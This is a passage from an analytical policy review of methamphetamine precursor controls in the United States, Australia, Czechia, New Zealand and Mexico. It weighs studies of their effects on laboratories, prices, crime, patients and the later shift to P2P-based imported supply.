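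### Where the replacement supply came from

Dobkin and colleagues infer that methamphetamine from elsewhere replaced the lost local production. Their main evidence is that local production fell while price and use did not change. In the published version of 2014, they add that producers seem to have obtained tablets from neighbouring states that had no law yet, but did not systematically move their laboratories there. Production abroad is therefore the most likely source.

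Some direct evidence supports this. Between 2004 and 2006, the amount of methamphetamine seized at the south-western border rose by 19 percent, and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35 percent. According to one official estimate, the share of supply from large laboratories, mostly Mexican, also returned to 80 percent after dipping to 65 percent just before the state laws. None of this is conclusive, because seizures also rise when officers search harder.

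Freylejer and Orr (2023) tested the explanation more directly in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*. They found that the laws reduced laboratory seizures most in the middle of the country, presumably because producers far from the Mexican border faced less competition from imports and so had more production to lose. In their economic model, built from data on seizures and prices, the laws raised the cost of domestic production by 114 to 190 percent, but imports offset 62 to 83 percent of the effect this would otherwise have had on prices. According to Giommoni and colleagues, imports in the model rose from about 60 percent of supply to 75–85 percent in the areas nearest the border, and from 40 percent to 60–75 percent in the areas farthest away.

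The two studies find price effects in the same direction, but the sizes do not quite match. Giommoni and colleagues take the model to mean that prices could have more than doubled without imports. If imports prevented 62 to 83 percent of a doubling, prices should still have risen by 17 to 38 percent, but the top of Dobkin and colleagues' range is 16 percent.

One possible reason is that methamphetamine has a national market. If dealers in two states buy from the same importers, a shortage in one state raises prices in both, and the term γ(t) removes the shared increase from the estimate. Average purity did drop sharply nationwide at the end of 2005, which raised the price of a pure gram. The share of hospital admissions with a positive test had been rising since 2002, but it began to fall at about the same time and was back to its 2002 level by the end of 2007. The laws may have contributed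 to these changes, but Mexico was tightening its own controls in the same years, and a comparison between American states cannot separate the two effects.

Imports can obscure the effects of precursor controls, as they probably did after the weaker rules of 2000. Nonnemaker, Engelen and Shive (2011), in *Are methamphetamine precursor control laws effective tools to fight the methamphetamine epidemic?*, examined the federal act of that year together with a stricter Californian law. They found some evidence that domestic production fell, but also evidence that prices fell, purity rose and more people entered treatment. The results varied with the comparison group. A limit on cold tablets is unlikely to make methamphetamine cheaper, so the more likely explanation is that supply from elsewhere grew quickly enough to outweigh any effect of the laws. That supply kept growing, and Brookings (2024)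 describes today's methamphetamine as cheaper and more potent than that of the early 1990s.

Retail controls also do worse than wholesale controls across the wider literature. Giommoni and colleagues count 7 of 25 retail measures as effective, compared with 5 of 10 wholesale measures and both of the company closures they examined. Several of the seven count as effective because the number of laboratories fell, with no sign that drug use fell too. This is probably because large producers never bought their ingredients at a pharmacy.

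### Fires, burns and contaminated homes

The laws also removed many dangerous methamphetamine laboratories from people's houses. *The Relationship between State Methamphetamine Precursor Laws and Trends* (McBride, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2008) describes the harm these laboratories cause. The chemicals burn skin and the fumes damage lungs, and children who live in the house are especially exposed. Police and firefighters face the same toxic compounds when they raid a laboratory or respond to an explosion. The waste contaminates soil and groundwater, and local governments often have to pay for the clean-up.

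Police seized 10,015 small laboratories in 2004 and about 2,159 in 2006, a drop of 78 percent. The laws caused only part of that drop. Dobkin and colleagues' estimate of five fewer laboratories per state per month, or roughly 3,000 a year nationwide, is a better measure of the laws' contribution. It leaves out laboratories that police never found and most of the waste that producers left behind. Mexico News Daily's *Methamphetamine is new drug of choice in Mexico's domestic market* reports almost 24,000 methamphetamine incidents in 2004, including dumpsites and abandoned equipment.

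Neither research team counted the fires or burns that the laws prevented, so we have to estimate them from the fall in the number of laboratories. If one laboratory in 20 caught fire in a year (an invented rate), 3,000 fewer laboratories would mean 150 fewer fires. The true number could be much higher or lower. But fires are one way police discover laboratories, so a large fall in discoveries probably includes a fall in fires.

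Part of the danger must have moved to Mexico along with the production, but a large plant makes far more of the drug per site than a kitchen does and is less likely to have children nearby. The product s·k from the earlier account looks close to 1 for harm from using methamphetamine and well below 1 for harm from making it at home, so a single figure for both would be misleading.

### Did crime fall or rise?

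A shortage may lead some users to steal less and others to steal more, which could explain why the 1995 shortage brought no clear drop in crime. For the state laws, the economist Rocco d'Este has reported first a fall in crime and then a rise.

The earlier draft, d'Este's *Breaking the Crystal Meth Economy*, used annual figures for 2,200 counties from 2001 to 2010 to compare states that adopted restrictions in 2005 with states that had adopted none. It found that burglaries and larcenies fell by 5 to 10 percent where the rules applied, and that murders arising from brawls and violent arguments fell by about 8 percent. The final version, *Breaking the Crystal Methamphetamine Economy* (d'Este, 2021), found instead that property and violent crime rose by around 3 to 4 percent, an effect that lasted for up to seven months. Because this result replaces the earlier one, Giommoni and colleagues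 are right to list the study as finding a rise.

It is less clear what changed between the two versions. Annual data can blur an increase that lasts only seven months, but that would make the increase look smaller, not turn it into a fall of up to 10 percent. The interpretation also changed. The draft argued that use had dropped by 30 to 35 percent, relying partly on national figures such as a 36 percent fall in positive workplace tests for methamphetamine between 2004 and 2006. Dobkin and colleagues compared states and could not link any such drop to the laws. By 2021, d'Este was warning about interventions with a limited effect on supply and no effect on demand.

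The evidence for a rise in crime is stronger in counties where laboratories had operated. This fits the draft's description of small producers, who were often heavy users cooking for themselves and a close circle of friends and family. After the laws, many of them would have needed money to buy the drug they used to make. A small, temporary rise in crime now looks more likely than a fall, but the estimate has already changed sign once, so some caution is warranted. In the University of Sussex's *The economics of crime*, d'Este recommends combining supply controls with harm reduction and programmes to reduce demand.

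### Smurfing and electronic tracking

A purchase limit works only if the seller knows what the customer has already bought. A paper logbook records only one shop's sales, so one person can exceed the limit by visiting several shops, without the extra buyers that smurfing requires.

GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a federal audit report, describes electronic systems that some American states adopted to check each sale against the buyer's legal limit. The systems combine records from different shops, so a clerk can refuse a sale that would put the buyer over the limit, even if the earlier purchases were made elsewhere. This works well against one person who shops around, but less well against smurfing, in which a group splits up the purchases so that no single buyer needs to exceed the limit. Against a group, the records are useful mainly to the police, who can look for patterns across buyers.

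Australia offers the best evidence on what tracking adds. In 2004, its law enforcement agencies reported that most of the country's illicit methamphetamine was made from pseudoephedrine bought at pharmacies, so retail controls could affect a far larger share of the supply than in the United States. The following year, Queensland introduced Project STOP, a real-time database developed by a company owned by the national pharmacists' guild, together with the state's police.

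*Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements* (Hattingh, Varsani and colleagues, 2016) describes how the recording system works. The pharmacist enters details from the customer's identity document. If the customer has bought pseudoephedrine too recently, the system displays their recent purchases and any earlier refusals, from any participating pharmacy. The pharmacist then decides whether to sell. Staff can record the sale as allowed, denied or a "safety sale", which means they handed over the product because they were worried about their own safety.

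Hattingh and colleagues analysed 2.57 million requests in Western Australia from December 2007 to February 2014. Pharmacists denied 0.9 percent of them, or about 23,000, and recorded 2.2 percent as safety sales. If most safety sales involved suspicious customers, staff who felt uneasy about a customer were more than twice as likely to record a safety sale as a refusal. Police could still follow up the records of these sales.

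Seasonal differences give a rough idea of whom the pharmacists refused. Requests were 44 percent higher in winter than in spring, as expected for a cold remedy, but refusals were only 7 percent higher. If demand from methamphetamine producers is steady all year, this suggests that perhaps one refusal in six went to somebody with an ordinary cold. The estimate is crude, but it suggests the refusals were fairly well targeted.

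Western Australia made the recording system compulsory in November 2010. Refusals, which had been growing by 14 percent a year, levelled off for six to eight months and then fell by an estimated 20 percent a year. Total requests also began to fall, by 7 percent a year. Hattingh and colleagues consider this a success against suspicious sales, and it may well be. But the study has no comparison state, and refusals could have fallen because buyers gave up, because they went to Victoria or New South Wales, where recording was still voluntary, or because the people they supplied switched to imported methamphetamine.

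Giommoni and colleagues summarise three Queensland studies that looked beyond the pharmacy. Ferris and colleagues (2016) found that the number of laboratories police detected drifted down at first, rose significantly once 90 percent of pharmacies had joined Project STOP, and then levelled off. The rise could be a success if tracking is meant to find laboratories, or a failure if it is meant to prevent production. Ferris and colleagues mention changes in production methods and police practice, a growing number of small laboratories, and imports.

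Mazerolle and colleagues (2017) found in *Pharmaceutical sales of pseudoephedrine* that neither arrests for producing methamphetamine nor arrests for possessing it changed significantly after Project STOP began. Arrests for supplying it increased by 88, and the increase lasted at least a year. We would expect this if the database gave police useful leads without making the drug much harder to produce, but it could also mean that more people were dealing.

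Treatment figures are harder to interpret. A 2012 doctoral thesis by McGuffog found about 33 extra admissions in the month after Project STOP started. Admissions then declined after January 2006, when the federal government made pseudoephedrine available only from a pharmacist in person. They jumped again when reporting became mandatory in 2008. Users may have sought help because the drug had become scarce, or more of them may have needed help. The first two measures came only about two months apart, so their effects are also difficult to separate.

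Roche (2017), in *Commentary on Mazerolle et al. (2017)*, suggested that successful local tracking might have contributed to Australia's rapid shift from powdered methamphetamine to the stronger crystal form. Much of the crystal came from Asia, and tracking may have made it more attractive to import the drug than to make it in Australia. Border detections rose by 47 percent between 2013–14 and 2014–15, and the weight detected almost doubled. If Roche is right, the controls helped to replace a weaker product with a more potent one, which would push k above 1.

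The timing fits only loosely. Border detections spiked from 2010 onwards, about five years after Queensland began tracking sales, and production was expanding in many parts of the world between 2009 and 2013. Imports would probably have grown without Project STOP, though perhaps more slowly. Roche presents the link as a possibility, and nobody has estimated what imports would have been without the database. The commentary's other argument does not depend on that link. The health system pays most of the cost of tracking, and as more of the drug arrives from overseas, tracking cold-tablet sales can do less to limit supply.

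## Stricter cold-medicine rules in Oregon, Mississippi, Czechia and New Zealand

A government that finds purchase limits and tracking too weak can require a doctor's prescription for cold medicines used to make methamphetamine. Oregon did so in July 2006, Mississippi in July 2010 and New Zealand in March 2011, while Czechia tightened its rules on the same medicines in steps from 2009. A prescription rule makes the medicine harder to get than a logbook does, both for people who make methamphetamine and for people with colds, so it is worth having only if it also prevents more harm.

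### Mississippi

Mississippi is the best place to test a prescription-only rule, because it had many small laboratories and acted four years after the federal limits. Scott Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, compared the state with a synthetic control, the mix of other places that best matched it on small laboratories seized in the three months to January 2010, unemployment, food assistance, cigarette taxes, medical cannabis laws and the number of people aged 15 to 49. The mix was 29 percent Tennessee, 27 percent District of Columbia, 24 percent Missouri and 20 percent Kentucky. Before the law, police seized about 79 small laboratories a month in Mississippi, and the figure for the synthetic control was about the same.

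Over roughly the next two years, police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, compared with 3,403 in the synthetic version, a reduction of 77 percent. To check whether the method would produce such a gap by chance, the researchers repeated the analysis for each of the 49 other places as if it had passed the law. None showed as large a drop, and Mississippi would rank first out of 50 by chance only 2 percent of the time.

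The District of Columbia had three laboratory incidents in ten years, so including it in the mix mainly brings the average down to Mississippi's level. Mississippi is effectively being compared with Tennessee, Missouri and Kentucky, which relied on electronic tracking. The 77 percent is therefore close to a direct comparison of a prescription rule with tracking.

The exact size of the fall is less certain. In a draft paper, *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs*, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2014) dated the change from February 2010, when the law passed, and found a fall of 65 percent. Tennessee also borders Mississippi, so if some producers moved there, the move would count twice, as a fall in Mississippi and a rise in the comparison.

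A gap in federal funding also makes the state counts harder to compare. Police have to report a laboratory to the national database only when the DEA pays for the clean-up, and the DEA had no money for this from February to October 2011. Missouri had its own clean-up programme, so the gap may have lowered its count less than Mississippi's. The table shows incident counts for eight states from GAO's audit, and these include dumpsites and abandoned equipment.

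| | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon (prescription from July 2006) | 632 | 232 | 67 | 17 | 21 | 11 |
| Washington | 962 | 547 | 337 | 70 | 46 | 33 |
| Mississippi (prescription from July 2010) | 561 | 359 | 299 | 960 | 937 | 321 |
| Alabama | 803 | 529 | 273 | 673 | 719 | 293 |
| Arkansas | 1,361 | 701 | 450 | 671 | 824 | 308 |
| Louisiana | 178 | 144 | 28 | 163 | 218 | 70 |
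| Tennessee | 2,369 | 1,751 | 903 | 1,494 | 2,153 | 2,326 |
| Kentucky | 622 | 616 | 336 | 743 | 1,359 | 1,758 |

Between 2009 and 2011, meth lab incidents fell by 67 percent in Mississippi, but they also fell by more than half in Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana. Carnevale Associates' *Pseudoephedrine Prescription Laws in Oregon and Mississippi* (2015), a review of trends without statistical tests, concluded from such figures that the link between the laws and the decline was spurious. That conclusion goes too far for Mississippi, because incidents in the three neighbouring states rose in 2010 and fell only in 2011, when the money for cleaning up labs ran out and Arkansas brought in a strict law of its own.

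In *Changing over-the-counter ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products to prescription only* (2012), James Cunningham, Callaghan and colleagues largely avoided the problem because their data stop in early 2011. They found that seizures in Mississippi dropped by about 29 a month, or 50 percent, with no comparable decline in nearby states. It therefore seems safe to conclude that seizures fell by at least half, and they may have fallen by 77 percent.

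Neither figure is good evidence of how much methamphetamine people used. Mississippi's treatment records for 2010 were incomplete and the state did not contribute to the main hospital database, so Scott Cunningham and colleagues looked at prices instead. They reasoned that users buy nearly the same amount whatever the price, so a real shortage should push the price up sharply. They found no significant change in price. The laboratories in question made at most 200 doses a batch, too little to matter much compared with imports from Mexico.

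However, the price test was not very sensitive. In three of the pre-law periods that the researchers used for matching, the synthetic price was about $10 above the actual Mississippi price of $70 to $80 a gram, so the test could easily have missed a 10% rise. It would also have missed people who made the drug only for themselves and stopped when they could not get tablets. The result rules out a shock like that of 1995, when the price tripled, but a small fall in use remains possible.

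### Oregon

Oregon's rule came too late to have much measurable effect. Incidents had already fallen by 63 percent between 2004 and 2005, after the state moved the tablets behind the counter, and police reported only 67 in all of 2006. James Cunningham and colleagues found that seizures in Oregon and nearby western states had mostly stopped falling months before the rule began and changed little afterwards. They found no significant impact and called this a floor effect, meaning the number was already too low to fall much further.

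GAO reached the opposite conclusion. Using a difference-in-differences model, it attributed a fall of more than 90 percent to the prescription rule. The auditors said the results differed because of the models used and when they extracted the data, since the DEA added more than 30,000 incidents to its database during 2012.

The design of the model probably matters more. It averages all the years before the rule, including 2002 to 2004, when Oregon had around 600 incidents a year. Oregon's early drop was steeper than the national one, so the model's estimate of the law's effect includes part of a decline that happened before the law existed. GAO also tried a synthetic control, but it fitted the data before 2006 so poorly that the auditors used it only to confirm the direction of the effect. A simpler check is to compare Oregon with Washington, which never required a prescription. From 2005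 to 2011, incidents fell by 95 percent in Oregon and 94 percent in Washington.

The lead researcher of a study at an Oregon hospital also linked the state's law to fewer medical problems from methamphetamine (Medical Xpress, 2010). But the federal limits took effect within months of Oregon's rule, and a study of one hospital cannot separate their effects. The improvement also did not last, as Carnevale Associates report that methamphetamine-related deaths in Oregon rose from 2007 and reached their highest level in 2014, when the drug killed more people in the state than heroin did.

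### Prescriptions compared with tracking

GAO mainly wanted to compare states that tracked cold-medicine sales electronically with states that required a prescription. Kentucky, Oklahoma and Tennessee had used electronic tracking longest, and by 2011 all three had more meth lab incidents than at any time since the sales limits of 2004 to 2006. In Oklahoma, incidents rose from 114 in 2007 to 1,006 in 2011. GAO blamed smurfing, in which groups of buyers each purchase a legal amount and pool it, and a simpler production method that suited people making small amounts for themselves.

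The tracking system blocked about 435,000 purchases in 11 states in 2011, or 2.7 percent of attempts. That count alone would have made the system look successful, even though the number of laboratories was rising. False identification made smurfing even harder to catch. In Tennessee, a ring of at least eight people used more than 70 false IDs, and the system blocked them only once in nine months.

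Blocking sales also had a drawback for the police. Indiana and Tennessee had previously used systems that allowed purchases over the limit but reported them, which gave officers a named suspect and sometimes grounds for a search warrant. Officers told GAO that investigations took longer after the switch to blocking, because buyers no longer broke the limit and so no longer stood out. In the terms of the earlier account, refusing more buyers had lowered q, the share of attempts that lead to a detection.

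Officials described wider benefits from the prescription rules. Mississippi counted 81 percent fewer children endangered by drugs in the first year, and Oregon had not removed a child from a home with an active laboratory since 2007. In south-eastern Missouri, where many towns had adopted prescription rules, incidents fell by nearly half in 2011 but rose by 7 percent statewide. Some producers may simply have moved elsewhere in Missouri, but it is notable that the local rules had any visible effect when buyers could find tablets without a prescription a short drive away.

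Between mid-2010 and July 2012, buyers with Mississippi identification made more than 172,000 purchases of cold medicine in Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee. Many presumably bought it to treat colds. But when Oregon's narcotics officers traced the tablets found at drug laboratories, every case they could resolve led to a neighbouring state. Arkansas and Alabama responded to cross-border buying with laws that, in effect, required Mississippi residents to show a prescription there too. These laws closed part of the loophole without affecting most local customers, and are a rare example of neighbours acting to stop displacement across their own borders.

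The officials GAO interviewed mostly favoured the rules they enforced, and GAO warned that their views do not represent other states. But its overall finding, that prescription rules reduced the number of laboratories and tracking did not, agrees with the better statistical evidence from Mississippi.

### Czechia

Czech producers had made methamphetamine in small kitchen laboratories since the 1970s, and in 2007 and 2008 they usually bought their pseudoephedrine tablets at local pharmacies. According to *The relationship between the regulation of licit medications containing pseudoephedrine* (Petruzelka, 2020), pharmacy sales gradually fell as the rules tightened, while people began smuggling the same medicines in from neighbouring countries with looser rules. When those countries tightened their rules too, supplies came from outside Europe. Many Czech producers could keep working with foreign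 tablets, whereas American producers who lost their tablets mostly lost their customers to Mexican imports.

The same researcher and Miroslav Barták tested the effects in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, using monthly data from 2004 to 2016. Because the rules came in gradually, the researchers searched each data series for points where its average shifted, rather than choosing a start date, and then checked whether any shift coincided with the new rules. They used heroin as the comparison.

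Neither methamphetamine arrests nor non-fatal poisonings changed around 2009. Monthly arrests rose from 112 to 158 in early 2013, and monthly poisonings doubled from 2.2 to 4.4 later that year. The researchers attribute much of this to the police making the drug market a priority in 2013. The poisonings figure covers only people who spent more than 24 hours in hospital. With about two cases a month, even a fall of a third would be hard to distinguish from chance.

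The study also claims that the rules helped organised and foreign groups enter the market. Arrests of foreign nationals for methamphetamine rose from 3.3 to 7.8 a month in mid-2009 and reached 14.9 after 2013, but Czech citizens still accounted for about nine arrests in ten. The evidence on organised crime is weaker. Arrests linked to it rose from 8 to 28 a month in early 2008, which the researchers attribute to producers working harder before the expected rules took effect. They then fell to 4 a month in 2010 and recovered only to 9, below the 15 a month recorded at the start of the study. The police data for 2009, the crucial year, were also missing, so the researchers estimated them from the other years.

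Small Czech producers survived the pharmacy rules. The Police of the Czech Republic's *Annual Report 2023* still describes traditional Czech methamphetamine as a typical product of small laboratories and the domestic market as largely self-sufficient. The *Annual Report 2024* notes a growing share of "non-original" methamphetamine, presumably made elsewhere. If imports are now replacing the local product, the change came some 15 years after the rules, so it would be hard to blame the rules for it.

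### New Zealand

New Zealand's government, unusually, planned its evaluation in advance. It made pseudoephedrine prescription-only as part of a wider plan against methamphetamine, recorded baseline figures and promised a progress report every six months. The most convenient account of the results is *Pseudoregulation* (Crampton, 2023), written by an opponent of the rule for the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank that favours lighter regulation. Most of its figures come from the government's own reports, so the main question is how well they support Crampton's conclusion that the policy failed.

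The market tightened a little at first. One measure of the average price rose from about NZ$700 a gram in 2008 to just over NZ$800 in 2011, and the share of frequent users who described purity as low doubled from 7 to 14 percent. By October 2014, price and purity were back near their baselines, and about twice as many users said the drug was getting easier to find as said it was getting harder. A year later, four times as many said it was getting easier. The median price was NZ$500 in 2017–18, and a broadcaster put the price at NZ$400 in 2023. If that figure is comparable with the 2009 average of NZ$738, the price fell by about 60 percent after inflation.

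These figures show that the rule did not make methamphetamine scarce for long. It may still have had some effect, because prices might have fallen even faster without it, and there is no comparison country to check against. One official series does show a decline in use, with the share of New Zealanders who reported using methamphetamine in the past year falling from 2.2 percent in 2007–08 to 0.9 percent in 2014–15. Crampton reports this decline but gives it little weight. That is probably right when judging the pharmacy rule, since users noticed no shortage that could have made them cut back.

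Pharmacies were also only one source of cold tablets. Traffickers had been importing them in bulk before 2011 and continued to afterwards. Border seizures then shifted sharply from tablets to finished methamphetamine. As in Czechia, rules on local pharmacy sales could not restrict tablets bought abroad.

New Zealand restored sales without a prescription in 2024. The number of laboratories that use tablets from local pharmacies would be a fairer test of that decision than methamphetamine use alone, because use can also rise with imports, which can grow for many other reasons.

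### What the rules cost patients

The best figures on lawful buyers come from Mississippi. GAO found that people there obtained about 749,000 packets of pseudoephedrine products in 2009, nearly all without a prescription, and about 191,000 in 2011, nearly all with one. That is a drop of about three-quarters, though the totals exclude Walmart, which does not share its sales data.

It isn't clear how many of those packets would have gone to people with colds. If most of them would have, sales of phenylephrine, the unrestricted substitute, should have risen. They fell by 4 percent, perhaps because many of the missing packets had been going to laboratories, or because patients did not think phenylephrine worked. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration judged it effective at the approved dose in 2007 but reached the opposite conclusion in 2023, so patients who went without it may have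 been right. Manufacturers had also recalled several phenylephrine products, which may have reduced sales.

Patients who still wanted pseudoephedrine had to contact a doctor, and some had to pay for an appointment. The burden was heaviest for people without insurance. Many patients got their prescription by telephone, and doctors' associations in both states reported no large increase in work. Officials and patient groups also told GAO that they had received few or no complaints. This is weak evidence that the burden was small, since few people file a complaint about difficulty getting cold medicine.

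Scott Cunningham and colleagues quote estimates that methamphetamine laboratories cost the United States $29 million in clean-up and $32 million in injuries and deaths in 2005. Police reported 17,866 incidents that year, so each cost about $3,400. At that rate, 2,637 fewer laboratories over two years saved Mississippi about $4.5 million a year, or $8 for each packet of cold medicine that people no longer bought. By this rough calculation, the rule did more harm than good if going without a packet caused the average buyer discomfort worth more than $8, even before counting doctors' fees.

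But that leaves out the cost of foster care. Tennessee spent about $70 million on foster care for the 1,625 children it removed from homes with laboratories between 2007 and 2011, or roughly $9,500 per reported incident. Adding this raises the saving in Mississippi to about $30 per packet, which is more than many people would pay for a few days' relief from a blocked nose. Some of these children would have gone into care anyway because their parents used the drug, so $30 may be too high. But patients lost nothing when the rule blocked packets that would have gone to a laboratory, which makes the rule look better than either figure suggests.

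### Temporary gains and permanent costs

All of these savings come from the first years of a rule. Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, argue that precursor controls were probably cost-effective at first. The benefit then eroded as producers and traffickers adapted, while people with colds could not avoid the rules and kept bearing the cost. The two economists conclude only that these costs *may* have used up much of the early gain.

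Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule prevents $4 million of harm in its first year, and that this benefit halves every year as suppliers adapt. The rule also costs lawful buyers $1 million every year. After three years it has produced a net gain of $4 million, but from the fourth year it costs more than it saves, and by the end of the eighth the whole gain is gone. Someone evaluating the rule after two years would have recommended keeping it permanently. Whether a government should repeal it depends on the benefit still to come, however good the first years were.

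Giommoni is more favourable to precursor controls, though mainly because of the wholesale rules of the 1990s. The best defence of prescription rules is that their continuing benefit is hard to see. A low count under such a rule may mean that small producers have lost interest, or that the rule is still stopping them. Mississippi's incidents rose from 182 in 2007 to 960 in 2009 while purchase limits were in force, so home production can return quickly when tablets are easy to get. The harm that prescription rules prevent also falls largely on children, neighbours and police officers who have no say, whereas most patients lose a few days of comfort. Oregon's remaining laboratories ran on tablets from neighbouring states, so a national rule might have achieved more than two isolated state rules.

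This defence weakens as imported methamphetamine becomes cheaper, because fewer people have a reason to make their own. Legislators in both states seem to have accepted this. The Hermiston Herald's *Bill erasing requirement for pseudoephedrine prescription passes House* (2021) quotes the Oregon bill's floor manager on the old rule: "It worked." The House then voted 54 to 4 to end it. In Mississippi, according to The Natchez Democrat's *Mississippi Capitol actions have real-life impact*, consumers had complained that other decongestants were too weak, and a senator pointed out that more of the state's methamphetamine now came from abroad.

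Oregon and Mississippi dropped the prescription requirement on 1 January 2022 and switched to electronic tracking, which GAO had found less effective against laboratories. Mississippi kept a monthly purchase limit one-fifth below the federal one (Mississippi Board of Pharmacy, 2023), and its legislature made the change permanent in March 2023. If small laboratories have come back since the switch, the prescription rule was probably still preventing them. Otherwise, patients in both states may have had to get prescriptions for years after the rule was no longer needed.

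## Mexico's pseudoephedrine ban and the change in production method

While American states were moving cold tablets containing pseudoephedrine behind the counter, Mexico began to restrict the chemical much further up the supply chain. Mexican laboratories made most of the methamphetamine that Americans used, so for a while these controls affected the large producers that pharmacy limits had missed. Then the producers switched to a starting material that the controls did not cover, and the drug they sell today is purer and cheaper than it was during the shortage.

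### Five measures in under three years

In November 2005, the Mexican government cut pseudoephedrine imports to match lawful demand. In February 2006, it required buyers to register in a federal database and sellers to report thefts, losses and unusual sales immediately. In March 2007, the authorities closed Unimed Pharm Chem de México, a company they accused of illegally importing more than 60 tons of pseudoephedrine, and seized over US$200 million in cash. From September 2007, pharmacy customers needed a prescription for pseudoephedrine. In July 2008, Mexico banned pseudoephedrine and ephedrine except for a few approved purposes, such as research.

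James Cunningham's team, which had studied the American rules of the 1990s, again used interrupted time series to test these measures in three papers. The results in the table come from Giommoni's summary, and a dash marks an outcome the team did not test.

| Measure | Treatment admissions, Mexico | Treatment admissions, Texas | US samples of the most potent type | Past-year users, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
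| Import limits, November 2005 | −12% | −11% | −41% | No change |
| Distribution rules, February 2006 | – | – | No change | – |
| Company closure, March 2007 | −56% | −48% | −27% | −35% |
| Prescription rule, September 2007 | No change | No change | No change | – |
| Ban, July 2008 | −15% | No change | No change | – |

The treatment figures come from the first paper, from 2010. Admissions for cocaine, heroin and alcohol did not change over the same period, according to Medical Xpress' *Drug control efforts in Mexico reduce methamphetamine treatment admissions* (2010). If each percentage is measured from the level just before the measure took effect, methamphetamine admissions in Mexico fell by about two-thirds overall.

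The close match between Mexico and Texas is the best reason to believe these results. American pharmacy limits came into force in the same years, and Texas adopted its own in August 2005, but these are unlikely to have reduced the number of people seeking treatment in Mexico. Similarly, a change in how Mexican clinics operate would not have reduced the number in treatment in Texas.

As in 1995, treatment admissions fell most when the authorities removed a supplier: the fall after the closure was much larger than after any of the rules. The import limits, however, preceded a bigger drop in the most potent samples. The rules may also have contributed to the fall in admissions after the closure, because the government's case against the company included false import permits, which are useful only where the government limits imports.

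The ban itself had little measured effect. The study found a 15 percent fall in Mexico and no change in Texas, but it ended within months of the ban, so the Mexican figure is an early estimate. The government had announced the ban in 2007, which gave producers time to prepare. According to the US Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States*, methamphetamine was already becoming easier to get in the United States from mid-2008, as the ban took effect.

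### Weaker methamphetamine and fewer users

Producers who start from pseudoephedrine get mostly d-methamphetamine, the more potent of the drug's two mirror-image forms. Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues (2013), in *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, examined drug samples in a federal database from January 2000 to April 2011. Unequal mixtures of the two forms rose from about 4 percent of methamphetamine samples before the controls to about 37 percent in 2010. The most potent type partly recovered in the western states but hardly at all in the centre and south.

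The researchers suggest that a sizeable part of the American supply became less harmful, assuming that weaker drugs cause less dependence. Users can take more of a weak drug, so harm probably fell less than potency did. Still, the weaker supply might help explain why treatment admissions fell after the 2005 import limits when the number of users did not.

The size of the drop in potency depends on the start date. The paper reports a 62 percent fall in samples of the most potent type, counting from January 2005, when Mexico had only decided to tighten its controls. The team's other two papers start in November. Giommoni finds no proof that the researchers chose the earlier date to fit the data, but notes that it coincides with a sharp shift that the other studies did not detect. Importers may have cut back in anticipation of the controls. But counting decisions as interventions gives researchers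 many more dates to choose from, and one of them is likely to fall near a drop.

The third paper, *Essential/precursor chemicals and drug consumption* (Cunningham, Liu and Callaghan, 2016), measured drug use directly, using a national survey with 723,283 respondents between 2002 and 2014. After the closure, the number of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past year fell by about 494,000, or 35 percent (95 percent confidence interval roughly 15 to 55 percent). The number who had used it in the past month fell by 45 percent, but this estimate is much less informative because its interval runs from almost zero to about 90 percent.

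The researchers report that the reduction lasted more than seven years, with a possible partial recovery in 2013. A shortage that was ending by late 2008 does not easily explain such a long reduction. Some people who stopped during the shortage may not have resumed, and others may never have started. But the staff of a congressional commission on China reported that methamphetamine abuse had kept increasing after the mid-2000s (USCC, 2016). Both could be true if fewer people were using a larger amount of a purer drug.

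Another reason for doubt is that past-year cocaine use in the same survey fell by 32 percent starting in December 2006, three months before the company closed. The researchers credit a separate American chemical control, but a change in tastes or tougher enforcement against traffickers in general could have reduced the use of both drugs. In the 2010 paper, cocaine treatment admissions held steady in both Mexico and Texas, which is evidence against a shared cause. The fall in methamphetamine use in 2007 is probably real, but the closure is unlikely to account for all seven years of lower use.

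### The move to P2P

Mexican production fell in 2007 and early 2008, and American prices peaked in 2007. By late 2008, according to the US Department of Justice, some traffickers had found new ways to obtain the restricted chemicals, and others had switched to the P2P method, which starts from phenyl-2-propanone (P2P) and needs no pseudoephedrine. This is tactical displacement again, though on a far larger scale than the switches between cold remedies in the 1990s.

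Production also moved back to the United States for a time. The department reports that American users and dealers made up for the missing imports with pseudoephedrine bought by groups of smurfs. Most of the increase came from small laboratories across the country, especially in the south-east. Authorities seized more laboratories in 2009 than in 2008, even though Mexican output had recovered by then. Mississippi's surge in small laboratories happened in the same years. Easier home production methods also contributed, but it looks as though Mexico's controls shifted some harm to American households through fires and contaminated homes.

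The purity of Mexican methamphetamine soon recovered. Counselor Magazine, a trade magazine for addiction counsellors, reports that it rose from 39 percent in 2007 to 88 percent in 2011, while the price of a pure gram fell from $290 to less than $90. At those prices and purities, an ordinary street gram would have fallen from about $113 to at most $79, a drop of at least 30 percent, while containing more than twice as much of the drug.

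Part of this was a return to normal, since the shortage was at its worst in 2007. But according to Dobkin and colleagues, purity had averaged about 57 percent in the years before the American state laws. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that purity was well above its old level by 2011.

### Supply and deaths since then

P2P has now almost completely replaced pseudoephedrine. The DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* found that producers had used some version of the P2P method for more than 98 percent of the seized samples analysed in the agency's 2023 profiling report. Purity averaged 95 percent through 2024. Purity measures the combined share of both forms of methamphetamine in a sample, so a pure sample can still be fairly weak, but the DEA describes the current product as potent too.

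American authorities seized about 133 tonnes of methamphetamine in 2024, slightly less than the year before. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Methamphetamine supply in North America*, seizures across the region declined between 2021 and 2024 after rising for most of two decades. A shortage should have lowered purity, as in 1995 and 2007, but purity stayed at around 95 percent. Seizures may have fallen because officers found a smaller share of the supply. Traffickers have also moved into new products, and the DEA's seizures of methamphetamine pills rose from 2.6 million to 3.2 million in a year.

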